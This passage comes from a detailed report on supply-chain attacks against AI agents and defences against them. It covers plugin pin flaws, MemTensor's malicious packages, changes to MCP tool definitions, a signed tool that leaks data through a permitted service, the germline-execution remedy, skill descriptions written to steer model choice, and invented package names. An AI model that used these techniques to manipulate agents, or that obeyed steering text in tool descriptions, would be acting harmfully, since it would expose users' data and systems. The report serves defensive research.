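| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix as of 21 September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the product |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) named the same versions of Claude Code and Codex on 6 October. The fixes by Anthropic and OpenAI are the best independent evidence that the flaw was real, since neither company had a reason to repair something that worked.

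AIR says that Plugin4Shell affected millions of agents, but that figure appears to count everyone running a vulnerable product, and an attacker also needed control of the repository behind a plugin the victim had installed. AIR also calls it the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, although `postmark-mcp` had shown a year earlier that attackers could reach agents through the packages they install. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and says that customers who used them were not affected.

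AIR calls the attack "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything. Sakis (2026) points out in *Plugin4Shell* that this holds only when automatic updates are on. Claude Code leaves them off by default for third-party marketplaces, so users of those marketplaces would have had to install or update the plugin themselves.

Marketplaces could do little about the flaw because the agent interprets the pin. According to AIR, a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which doesn't allow the misleading names that this form relies on. But that would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it wouldn't help users of Gemini CLI. People who still use an unrepaired agent can compare the installed commit with the pin themselves and turn off automatic updates, though turning off updates doesn't repair a plugin that has already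 arrived with the wrong code.

Ordinary software has had trouble with pinned commits too. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, such as building and publishing a program, and its users often pin the outside code in those jobs to a commit. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that attackers exploited gaps in this arrangement to disguise malicious commits, and that GitHub's new lockfiles for these jobs leave questions about provenance unresolved. Agent developers therefore can't assume that pinning as practiced in ordinary software is sound.

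A firm can add its own check on top of the agent's. Workloft, which runs its own agents, did this after reading about malicious clones of coding skills. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a script that hashes every file in 60 installed skills, plugins and local packages, none of which previously had a pin covering the whole component. At 4 a.m. each day, the script compares the files with the stored hashes, which takes about six seconds, and sends a message listing anything that has changed. Staff must wait 14 days before approving a changed component, unless they give a written reason.

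Workloft tested the script on ten planted cases and reports that it handled all of them correctly. Seven involved suspicious changes, such as an extra line in a skill's instructions or an edit that kept the file's size and date the same. The others were a deleted skill, a harmless new skill and a case with no changes. The company's existing scanner missed all six of the suspicious changes it was tested on.

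The script's developers designed this small test, and hashing should detect any edited file. The script runs on a schedule and raises an alarm without stopping the agent, so a skill that changes at five in the morning could run for most of a day before anyone is alerted. The swapped code in Plugin4Shell could have done its damage in that time. The script also wouldn't have detected the new instructions in AIR's test, because they were on a web page.

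### Stolen publishing credentials

MemTensor develops MemOS, open-source software that lets agents remember things between runs. MemTensor's npm packages include a plugin that connects MemOS to OpenClaw, a program for running agents. On 23 September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of this plugin and of `MemoryOS`, MemTensor's package on PyPI.

According to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the added code searched the machine for passwords and access keys, including those for publishing other packages, and sent them to the attackers. The malicious npm plugin started the credential-stealing program when OpenClaw's gateway started, and again whenever the agent recalled a memory. During memory recalls, it also handed over the text of the user's prompt.

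The attackers didn't use npm's installation scripts, according to the Taiwanese news report *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026). The malicious code ran as part of the plugin's normal work. Turning off installation scripts would therefore not have helped, and the field in npm's lockfile that flags them would have given no warning.

Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the npm plugin were malicious, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean. 林 reports that the attackers seem to have been testing their code between releases. A reviewer would have been right to approve 0.1.24, but an agent that accepted 0.1.25 because of that review would have installed malware.

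A project that accepted the range `^0.1.20` could have received any of the five versions. An exact pin on 0.1.20 would have excluded all of them, and a pin on 2.0.33 would have done the same for `MemoryOS`. The published advice was to return to those two versions, replace any credentials that the malware could have read, and block the attackers' server. PyPI quarantined its package, but the malicious npm versions were still available when The Hacker News published its report that day.

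A signature would have been less reliable than a pin. SafeDep, a security firm that analysed the attack, found that the attackers pushed commits that made MemTensor's automated release jobs leak their publishing tokens. 林 adds that these commits came through a maintainer's GitHub account. The registries therefore received uploads with valid credentials.

An attestation might still have exposed the attack if MemTensor's earlier releases had carried signed statements that its official release job had built them. If the attackers had then uploaded new versions from their own machine, a client could have noticed that the statement was missing. But the attackers could already change what the release job did, and if they had used it to build the malicious version, that version would have carried a genuine attestation.

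In the TrojanPony campaign, attackers published clones and also used a stolen GitHub token to alter 20 real developers' repositories, according to ThreatRoundup. Clients that trusted these repositories would have accepted the changes unless they enforced a pin on an earlier commit, which would have kept them on the developers' own code.

The evidence that MemTensor's packages were malicious is strong. Aikido, SafeDep, Socket and StepSecurity each published a report. All four firms sell security products, but PyPI, which doesn't, also acted against the package. The harm is much less clear, since the reports give no count of victims. MemOS has about 11,500 stars on GitHub, but stars don't measure installations. The malware contained code for spreading itself through other packages, though 林 says that nobody had yet seen it do so.

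The malicious versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC, and Socket published its report, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026), at 09:16. A seven-day wait before accepting new releases would have given users most of a week to read the warning, but npm would still have had to remove the malicious versions before the wait ended.

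林 advises users to search their lockfiles and SBOMs for the package names to find out whether they installed a bad version. That works for a developer's project, where the lockfile is usually stored with the code. But if an agent had installed the plugin partway through a job on a temporary machine, the only record might have been lost with the machine, and the firm wouldn't know whether it had to replace its passwords.

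## Experiments on pinned and signed tools

Experiments let researchers compare the same attack with and without a pin or a signature check, whereas incident reports only describe what happened under whatever protection the victims had. Someone has to add the check first, because MCP doesn't require one. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) tested a real client and server in July 2026, and no changed tool definition triggered a request for fresh approval.

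### Which changes a pin should catch

A client that pins only some fields of a tool definition leaves the others open to change. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) counted which fields 1,856 MCP tools had. All had a name, a description and an input schema, while 325 had annotations and 234 had an output schema. A hash of the whole definition covers the optional fields too.

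Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) report in *SchemaCaps* that mcp-scan, a security scanner, pinned only the tool description. They found no evidence that any of the eight clients and scanners they examined asks for approval again when a tool's input schema becomes more permissive, though they couldn't tell for two of them.

One example is a real update to Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. The update added an optional `shell` argument to the server's `execute_command` tool. Every old call still worked, but the model could now choose the program that interprets the command, so a firm's rules about safe commands might no longer hold.

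Ameur and colleagues measured how often a stricter pin would interrupt people by installing 604 releases of 39 public servers and comparing the tool lists of successive releases. The table shows how many re-approval requests for existing tools each rule would have produced over 565 updates.

| What triggers a request | Requests | What the rule still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the description or input schema | 2,004 | New behaviour behind the same definition |
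| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | New behaviour, altered descriptions |
| A schema change that breaks old calls | 617 | New behaviour, altered descriptions, and 412 changes that allowed more than before |
| A schema change that may allow more than before | 645 | New behaviour, altered descriptions |

Most of the requests came from popular third-party servers. Under the strictest rule, their users would have faced about eight requests per update, compared with one every three updates for the official reference servers. A client could show all the changes from one update together, but somebody would still have to read them. At least 76 of the changes, about 4% of the 2,004 requests, added or widened an argument that controls something important, such as where data goes. A person who approved everything out of habit would therefore seldom be wrong. The share could be very different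 in another sample, because two servers accounted for 62 of the 84 changes that an automatic search flagged as important.

The last rule in the table is Ameur and colleagues' own. A program checks whether the new schema could allow anything that the old one didn't, and the client asks for approval if it could or if the program can't tell. When they replayed six real changes of this kind, including the `shell` argument, their rule caught all six, while the rule about broken calls caught none. But their rule ignores descriptions, so it would accept the sentence about bank statements in the earlier `send_email` example. A full pin would catch that edit, but it produces three times as many approval requests.

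Badhe and Tiwari tried to reduce false alarms for skills. Their check verifies the publisher, restricts imported packages and measures how much an update changes the skill's instructions. It caught 92.5% of the malicious updates they prepared but also flagged 37% of the benign ones, often because an author had reorganised the text. A hash of the whole skill would have flagged every update.

### Changes that a pin doesn't show

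A pin also has to hold until the call runs. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, studied calls that wait for approval while the operator switches the server to another version. GitHub's MCP server has a tool that creates repositories. If a call omits the `private` field, version 1.4.0 creates a private repository, but version 1.3.0 creates a public one. If the model reads the 1.4.0 definition and the operator rolls the server back to 1.3.0 before the call runs, a call that the user approved as private will create a public repository.

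In two other servers, the definition stayed the same between releases but the effect changed. For example, one release of the database server DBHub refused to alter data in read-only mode, while an earlier release accepted the identical call and altered the database.

Kim and Kang compared several policies on six waiting calls, three of which would have had a public effect after the switch to a new version. Allowing calls to run only on the exact version the model had seen stopped all six, including the three safe ones. Approving the new version as a whole completed all six, with three public effects. Their own method uses the server's source code to determine what each call would do. It completed the three safe calls and blocked the other three, but someone has to write and review a profile of each server first, and they had profiles for four servers.

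A tool's responses can also change while its version pin stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent test requests to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave responses that differed from the recorded ones under unchanged version pins, three of them after a reinstall at the same versions. Such a change isn't necessarily malicious, but a hash of the tool's definition can't reveal it, even if the hash is signed, as Bhatt and colleagues proposed in ETDI.

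Chen and colleagues propose storing a tool's responses to a set of requests when somebody approves it, then repeating a random selection of those requests before later use. In a trial with an agent, this check reduced the number of tasks corrupted by a changed tool from 15 to 9 out of 16. Two altered tools always passed because none of the stored requests triggered the altered behaviour. A tool that secretly copied data elsewhere but replied as usual would also pass.

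### A signed tool that leaks data to a permitted service

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of secret copying. In its threat model, the attacker controls everything in a tool's release, including its code, its dependencies and all later updates. Each release is signed with the publisher's genuine key, as happened with xz. The tool does its advertised job, so ordinary tests find nothing wrong. The attacker's hidden code tries to send confidential data to somebody who shouldn't have it, if necessary inside a request to a service the tool is allowed to contact.

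In the main example, a firm's agent has a tool that reads scanned PDFs using an outside text-recognition service. The firm allows the service to receive invoices but not salary sheets. The agent first uses the tool on a salary sheet, and hidden code in the tool keeps a copy in memory. When the agent later sends an invoice for recognition in the same session, the tool adds the salary sheet to the request. The tool's signature is valid, and the service is on the list of permitted destinations.

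Restarting the tool for every call would clear its memory and stop this leak. But if one call involves both the invoice and the salary sheet, the hidden code can combine them without storing anything between calls.

Aun and colleagues ran the memory attack against MCPGuard-Dynamic, which Meta released as open source in May 2026. MCPGuard places small programs in the Linux kernel to restrict which files a tool may open, which programs it may run and which hosts it may contact. In three trials with these controls on, MCPGuard blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted host. But the signed tool still leaked documents through the text-recognition service in every trial, under all seven configurations of MCPGuard. It did the same when the only protection was a signature check with a pinned publisher key.

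MCPGuard controls where a tool can send data but doesn't guarantee which data it sends, so this isn't a bug. The direct comparison is also small, since only this attack ran in matched form under both MCPGuard and the proposed remedy, three times each.

### A fresh copy of the tool for every call

The remedy, which Aun and colleagues call germline execution, limits what the tool's code can see instead of trying to judge the code. Suppose the agent makes one call that involves both the invoice and the salary sheet. The steps are as follows:

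1. At installation, the agent's platform checks the signature and starts the tool in a confined process, the germline, which never receives user data.
2. When the call arrives, a trusted program called the broker reads the labels on the documents, but not their contents, and works out who may see what. The recognition service may see the invoice. The agent may see both documents.
3. The broker checks that the germline has only one thread, no unexpected open files and no writable memory that it shares with another process. If a check fails, the broker refuses to run the tool.
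4. The broker copies the germline for the recognition service. This copy receives the invoice, but only the name of the salary sheet.
5. The copy has no network connection, so it hands its request to the broker. The broker sends the request to the service, passes back the reply and then kills the copy.
6. The broker makes a second copy for the agent, with both documents. It never forwards this copy's requests to the recognition service. If a request is identical to the one the first copy made, the broker returns the recorded reply. Otherwise it returns a placeholder and logs the mismatch.
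7. The second copy gives its result to the agent, with labels for all the kinds of data that could have influenced it. The broker then kills this copy too.

The hidden code still runs in both copies, but in the first it has no salary data to leak, and in the second it can't reach the service.

Most calls in the test session needed only one copy, because everyone involved was allowed to see the same data. A tool that needs to keep data between calls can save it through the broker, which keeps separate stores for data with different permissions. Anything the tool keeps only in its own memory disappears after the call.

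### Leaks and running costs

For the main experiment, Aun and colleagues wrote 51 attack cases and ran each three times under each kind of protection, for a total of 153 runs per kind. They planted random strings in the confidential files and searched everything the outside services received for those strings, including versions in several common encodings.

| Protection | Runs with a detected leak |
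|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, with labels on each reply | 108 (70.6%) |
| Labels, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| Labels and limits, with a new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution, but with all the data in a single copy | 9 (5.9%) |
| Germline execution | 0 |

Starting a new process for every call prevented most of the leaks that remained after confinement, and separating the data within a call prevented the rest. The result of zero leaks covers 51 cases that the team devised, so it is weaker evidence than 153 independent attacks would be.

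The researchers also had a language model write malicious versions of a note-reading tool, and 91 of these leaked data when nothing stopped them. A list of permitted hosts blocked the 71 that contacted an attacker's server but not the 20 that used a permitted one. Germline execution stopped all 91. In another test, a language model chose every tool call. It completed all seven tasks under germline execution, and no leak appeared.

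A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process. A call with three copies took 97 milliseconds. Four official MCP servers ran without code changes and gave the same answers as before over 780 calls, except for clock times. Their median response times rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice because a model takes seconds to respond.

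### The theorem and its limits

Experiments can cover only the attacks that somebody thought of, so Aun and colleagues also prove a theorem about every signed release, whatever its code. Under their assumptions, the requests that reach a service depend only on information the service is allowed to see: the public details of the call, the permitted documents, saved data and replies, and the clock and random seed that the broker supplies. If somebody repeated the call with a different salary sheet and changed nothing else, the recognition service would receive the same requests. If the tool uses randomness that the broker doesn't control, the requests could differ by chance, but their probabilities would stay the same.

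The proof traces how data flows. Only one copy can reach the service. That copy starts without user data, receives only what the service may see, and communicates only with the broker, so nothing it sends can depend on the salary sheet.

The theorem relies on five assumptions:

- Each copy can communicate only through the broker, and the timing of requests doesn't count as communication.
- The germline contains no user data.
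- The operating system's kernel, the broker, the signature check and the firm's labels are all correct.
- The arguments of a call are public, and confidential content travels separately as labelled documents.
- A reply from a service may contain anything that the service was allowed to see, and the broker labels it accordingly.

The assumption about arguments is awkward for a tool like `send_email`, whose message text is an argument. The theorem wouldn't cover that text unless the client passed it as a labelled document. The firm also has to label its data and decide what each service may see, and the broker would enforce any mistakes in those labels or decisions.

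A copy could still signal by sending its requests early or late. The channel that Aun and colleagues measured fell from at least 37.9 bits a second to at most 0.61 when the copies ran one after another.

The theorem also treats each host as a single destination, so it doesn't rule out the attack by `postmark-mcp`, the malicious email package from 2025, which sent its blind copies through Postmark, a service that had to receive the emails anyway. Stopping those copies would take a rule about who may receive the firm's email. The theorem covers only the disclosure of data, and Aun and colleagues rely on other defences to stop harmful commands sent to a permitted service, such as a request to delete files.

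The broker can't copy a tool that runs on somebody else's machine, such as the vendor's accounting server, so it has to treat every reply as if it might contain any data the server has been allowed to access. In a small test, this stopped two leaks that ordinary labels missed, but it also blocked three public posts by a non-malicious tool, compared with one under ordinary labels.

### Checking what a skill can do

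Another approach is to examine a component's behaviour before anyone installs it, but simple checks did badly on the 52 malicious releases in Aun and colleagues' collection. A code scan flagged only one release after they had disguised the code. A short trial with decoy data flagged 28.

Bhardwaj built SkillFortify, a more thorough analyser for skills. It estimates which resources a skill could use, such as files or the network, and compares them with what the skill declares. Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes can't exceed its declared powers, as long as the analyser's model covers the skill's behaviour. The model doesn't cover deceptive names or code that the skill downloads later.

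SkillFortify also writes a lockfile that stores each skill's hash, version and analysis result. Bhardwaj generated the file twice for each of ten sets of skills and got identical bytes every time. Developers need this repeatability to notice real changes in the lockfile. The result doesn't show that an agent would refuse a skill that no longer matched.

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) also compares a skill's declared capabilities with its actual ones, using a list of 29 capabilities. Ordinary programs analyse the code, and a language model reads the instructions. A second step uses the results to decide whether the skill is malicious.

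A mismatch alone is a poor warning sign. Wu and colleagues examined 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry and found at least one mismatch in 80% of them. Their classifier attributed about four fifths of the mismatches it labelled to developer oversight.

The table compares error rates on each team's own test set. Badhe and Tiwari's rules include signature, hash and version checks.

| Method | Malicious skills in the test | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
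|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj's analyser | 270, all generated | 92.6% | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 360, all generated | 96% | 1% |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 44 real ones | 64% | 2.4% |
| Badhe and Tiwari's rules | Generated | 47.1% | 0% |
| The same rules with a language model's judgement | Generated | 92.1% | 20% |

Badhe and Tiwari's low figure for rules is partly due to their choice of attacks. Only three of their six attack types violate a signature, hash or version rule, so a result near one half is unsurprising.

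Behavioural checks still need pins. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) ties each test result to a hash of the skill's contents, so any edit invalidates the result.

### Attacks written by researchers and real ones

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that generated malicious skills are much easier to detect than real ones. Their method detected 96% of the generated skills and 28 of the 44 real ones (64%). With so few real samples, the true rate for real skills could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 76%, still well below 96%. On the same 44 skills, a language model alone detected 32%, and a component of Cisco's rule-based scanner detected 39%.

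Real malware is also rare, so false alarms matter more. Bhardwaj cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If Wu and colleagues' method performed on that collection as it did on the real samples, it would catch about 100 of the 157 and wrongly flag about 2,400 benign skills. Reviewers would examine roughly 25 alarms for each malicious skill they found. The cited study probably missed some malicious skills, so the real ratio might be somewhat better.

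Bhardwaj acknowledges this problem. A program generated all 540 skills in the benchmark, and each malicious one uses a single type of attack. Bhardwaj expected that tracking the flow of data would reveal attacks that simple pattern matching missed, but it found no additional attacks, and the benchmark can't show whether the cause was the technique or the examples. Real benign skills often run other programs and use the network, so they would probably set off more alarms than the benign skills in the benchmark.

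*MalSkillBench* (2026) improves on this by running each generated skill in an isolated environment. It keeps a skill only if the expected behaviour appears or, for attacks made of instructions, the agent recognises the attack and refuses. This removes attacks that do nothing, though a working attack may still look nothing like what a criminal would write.

The same doubt applies to the signed tools that Aun and colleagues wrote, and they don't claim that their generated versions show how common such code is. Recent incidents used both of the routes they tested. The malware in MemTensor's packages sent stolen passwords to the attackers' own server, which a list of permitted hosts could have blocked, while `postmark-mcp` used a service that its victims had chosen to trust. None of the incidents described earlier involved a tool that saved a document from one call and hid it in a later request.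 Attackers may not have needed this method while simpler ones worked, and victims would also struggle to notice such a leak.

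## Experiments in which the agent picks its own components

In the experiments on pins and signatures, researchers chose the tool first and then tested whether it changed or leaked data. A lockfile also records a choice somebody has already made. When an agent needs a new component mid-task, the model chooses it, usually from a short description.

### How an agent searches for a tool

An agent reads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, but a public registry has too many skills for this, so the agent has to search an index. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) report in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* that OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, offered about 64,000 skills in May 2026. At roughly 100 tokens per skill, their names and descriptions would take up about 6.4 million tokens.

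Badhe and Tiwari built a typical search system for their tests. The agent describes what it needs, for example "convert invoice amounts from dollars to euros". A small model turns that request into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, and has already done the same for every skill in the index. Texts with similar meanings tend to get lists that point in similar directions, which the index measures by cosine similarity:

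similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* is the embedding of the request and *d* is the embedding of the skill. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The index returns the 50 closest skills, filters cut these to five, and a language model picks one. The model's input includes each candidate's description and declared permissions but not its code or full instructions.

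Registries may add other signals, such as download counts. Saha and colleagues model ClawHub's ranking as the sum of a word-matching score, an embedding score and 0.08 × log(1 + downloads). If the logarithm is natural, each tenfold increase in downloads adds about 0.18, so a skill with 50,000 downloads gets roughly 0.37 more from this term than one with 500. A closer match to the request can make up that difference.

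Suppose the bookkeeper's agent searches for exchange rates and gets three candidates:

| Tool | Description | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `ecb_rates` | Gives the European Central Bank's euro rate for a date | The same |
| `fast_fx` | The most accurate converter, trusted by accountants | Adds a 2% margin to every rate |
| `invoice_fx` | Converts a whole invoice to euros | Uploads the invoice to its publisher |

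All three files match the hashes in the registry, and each publisher has signed its own tool. Nobody has tampered with anything or used a false identity, so the agent can't use these checks to choose between the tools. The bookkeeper needs the official rate for the invoice date and doesn't want customers' details to leave the firm. That points to `ecb_rates`, but a firm that is paid through the company behind `fast_fx` might need that company's rates. In a project with a lockfile, a developer would have chosen the tool before recording the first hash.

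### Descriptions written to win

A tool's author can influence whether an agent picks it by editing its description. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two tools with the same function and arguments. When the descriptions were also identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool listed in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The team ran every later comparison in both orders to cancel out this bias.

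They then added a sentence to one description, calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and asking models to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Claiming that the tool was "actively maintained" gave it an advantage of more than four to one, and combining several such claims raised the advantage to twelve to one. Of the ten models they tested, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was the most sensitive to the sentence about effectiveness.

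Choosing the edited tool did no harm here, because the two tools were otherwise identical and the model had to pick one. The experiment also used 2025 models, but Saha and colleagues found similar effects with skills in 2026. They rewrote only the descriptions of real ClawHub skills, and four models chose the rewritten version over the equivalent original in 77.6% of trials, compared with about 50% if they had no preference.

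Badhe and Tiwari had a model choose among five skills, one of them malicious. When the malicious skill carried a false endorsement such as "Official Skill", the model chose it in 45.6% of queries, more than twice the rate expected by chance. When its description contained instructions meant to steer the choice, the model chose it in only 4.7%. A filter that removed unsupported claims cut the success rate of false endorsements to 8.7%. The published results count only malicious choices, so they don't show whether the filter also made the agent worse at choosing among benign skills.

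Attackers can also influence which skill an agent picks without boasting about the skill. In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) shifted the choices of eight models using wording that contained no instruction to pick a particular skill. Human reviewers seldom objected to the wording.

But a malicious skill first has to reach the shortlist. Saha and colleagues added about 20 tokens to each of 100 skills, choosing the words by trial and error to raise the skill's score in the search model. When ranked against 20 leading skills in its category, the altered skill reached the top three in 56% of cases and the top ten in 80%, compared with about 14% and 50% for random placement. Words chosen using a different search model did little better than random placement, so the attacker needs to be able to query the one the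 agent's search uses.

Download counts offer some protection. Under the simulated ClawHub ranking, altered versions of brand-new skills won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later. But attackers can gain downloads too, as with the cloned skills that had 1.7 million installs. They can also publish many copies. When Badhe and Tiwari's index contained 15 near-identical malicious skills, at least one reached the top five for 93.2% of queries. Removing near-duplicates and skills with inconsistent descriptions or permissions reduced that share to 26.6%.

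### Package names that models invent

An agent may also skip the search and name a package from memory. If the package doesn't exist, an attacker can register one under that name and wait for somebody to install it. Researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent packages, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Their rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with open weights, invented 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed among leading models.

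It is hard to measure how often models invent package names, because valid imports can be miscounted as inventions. In the November revision, Churilov checked each name against the live registries, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Many of the discarded cases were correct import statements for packages whose module has a different name. Djire (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that earlier methods had also counted modules built into some programming languages as inventions.

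All five of Churilov's models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Such registrations seem uncommon so far. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. If models mention the registered names as often as the other invented ones, roughly one in 2,000 package mentions is a registered invented name. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries later removed.

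These figures exclude real packages that were the wrong choice, because Churilov counts a name as invented only if no package had that name at the time. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models run locally and found that half of the wrong names they gave belonged to lookalike or low-quality packages already on PyPI. Checking that a package exists would miss these mistakes. The share could be different in ordinary work, because some of the paper's prompts were deliberate bait.

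Churilov's models also answered without tools, whereas an agent can read the project's files and query a registry. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) included a project that used the Celery library but didn't name the package in its documentation. All seven models found the right name every time, though Celery is well known. However, *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) found that harmless-looking text in a skill could make models invent more package names, and that coding agents then tried to install them.

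Giving the model search results from a list of real packages reduced invented names in 18 of Djire's 32 combinations of model and programming language. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes blocking invented names while the model is still writing. Another option is to look the name up just before installation, which works with any model. None of these methods helps once an attacker has registered the name and the list includes it.

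### Old versions and existing pins

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether coding agents keep to a project's lockfile. The closest experiments use manifests, the files where developers list their direct dependencies.

Agents follow pins in a manifest even when the pinned version has a known vulnerability. Bagmar and Saraf asked agents to set up projects that pinned ten popular Python packages to versions with published vulnerabilities. They tried nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands. In 270 runs, no agent refused the vulnerable version. Claude Opus 4.8 named the flaw after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and in 15 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, while the other combinations gave no warning. In a smaller test with one package, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten runs when the prompt told it to check versions for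 known flaws, and in two of ten without that instruction.

Most of the agents also accepted an unfamiliar registry. In one test, the requirements file had a line pointing to the attacker's server, and only Opus in Claude Code caught it every time. The harness made a large difference. When a similar attack was placed in the project's instructions, Opus caught it in all ten runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. On another attack, Sonnet did better in Copilot CLI. A firm therefore can't assume that a model that was careful in one harness will be careful in another.

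The problem looks milder in agents' real contributions to public projects. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 proposed changes written by agents. Only 1.3% added a new dependency, and agents specified a version in 75% of those cases. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, found that when agents added or updated a dependency, they picked a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents and people may have been working on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are worse at the same job.

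One cause of outdated versions is that agents write version numbers from memory. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks that didn't mention any package, and ran each task three times. Among the runs in which the agent used the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Both did so in every task for GitHub Actions, such as by writing `actions/checkout@v4` when version 7.0.1 was current. Without those tasks, the rates fall to about 10% and 22%. Neither agent declared an outdated version of the expected package on npm or PyPI, where they mostly used commands that look up the latest release. Some of the old versions were chosen deliberately to keep a project working with old software.

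Sharma and colleagues then added a check that blocks an outdated declaration and gives the agent the version to use. Opus ended up with the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs with an outdated declaration, and DeepSeek did in 52 of 54. In 11 runs, DeepSeek suspected that the message was an attack because the recommended releases were newer than DeepSeek's training data. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a user-installed check, and Opus accepted them without suspicion.

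A check that always requires the latest release conflicts with waiting before accepting new releases. On the morning of the MemTensor attack, the check would have blocked the clean version 0.1.24 as soon as the malicious 0.1.25 appeared. A safer rule would require the newest release that has been out for a week and has no known flaw, with an exception for urgent fixes.

### Approved lists, curated registries and verified namespaces

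With an approved list, someone at the firm reads about the three exchange-rate tools before the agent starts, picks `ecb_rates`, and records its publisher and hash. The agent can still search, but only within the list. This also protects against most invented names and persuasive descriptions, but the firm has to keep the list up to date.

A curated registry spreads that work across many users. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes registries that admit skills centrally, others that add rules for how skills may change, and package managers that check whether a skill follows the required format. Strict admission also excludes good skills. Badhe and Tiwari's strictest check, described earlier, rejected a fifth of the benign ones. Their collection has 20 to 25 similar skills per kind of task, so losing a fifth would usually leave plenty of substitutes. But if an unusual task has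 only one suitable skill, wrongly rejecting it would leave the agent with none.

A verified namespace reserves a set of names for one organisation. On npm, only the Ember organisation can publish packages whose names begin with `@ember/`. Four of Churilov's 104 shared names begin that way, so outsiders can't register them, but the other 100 lack this protection. A namespace also doesn't stop a model from choosing a similar package elsewhere.

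The registry has to tie the name to its owner correctly. npm's Trusted Publishing lets a chosen code repository publish a package without a stored password. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom found npm was identifying the repository by its name instead of its permanent number. This left more than 1,500 packages open to attack until GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix on 2 October.

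### Resolving and locking before anything runs

A firm can also let the agent search freely but stop it from running what it finds until the client has recorded and checked it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that this check belongs between the agent's proposal and the install command, a point that existing controls don't reliably cover. For the bookkeeper's PDF library, the procedure could work like this:

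1. The agent names the library and explains why it needs it. It has no permission to install anything.
2. The client checks the name, the registry, the age of the release and its known vulnerabilities.
3. A separate program works out which other packages the library needs and selects an exact version of each.
4. The client downloads the files without running them, computes their hashes and writes a lockfile.
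5. A person or a written policy approves the complete set.
6. The installer accepts only files that match the lockfile, and the agent continues its task.

Finding out what some Python packages depend on requires running their code, so in the third step the program should accept only prebuilt packages or run in a sandbox.

Bagmar and Saraf tested a simple version of the second step. Their check intercepts Python install commands and screens names, sources and versions. It caught ten of the eleven attacks they tried and wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages. They had written the check with those attacks in mind, and it doesn't cover commands that install packages without naming them.

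*Maven-Lockfile* (2025) offers a model for the fourth step in Java projects. If a proposed change edits the dependency list or the lockfile, an automated job generates a new lockfile and adds it to the proposal. Otherwise, the job compares the existing lockfile with the project and stops the build if the two don't match.

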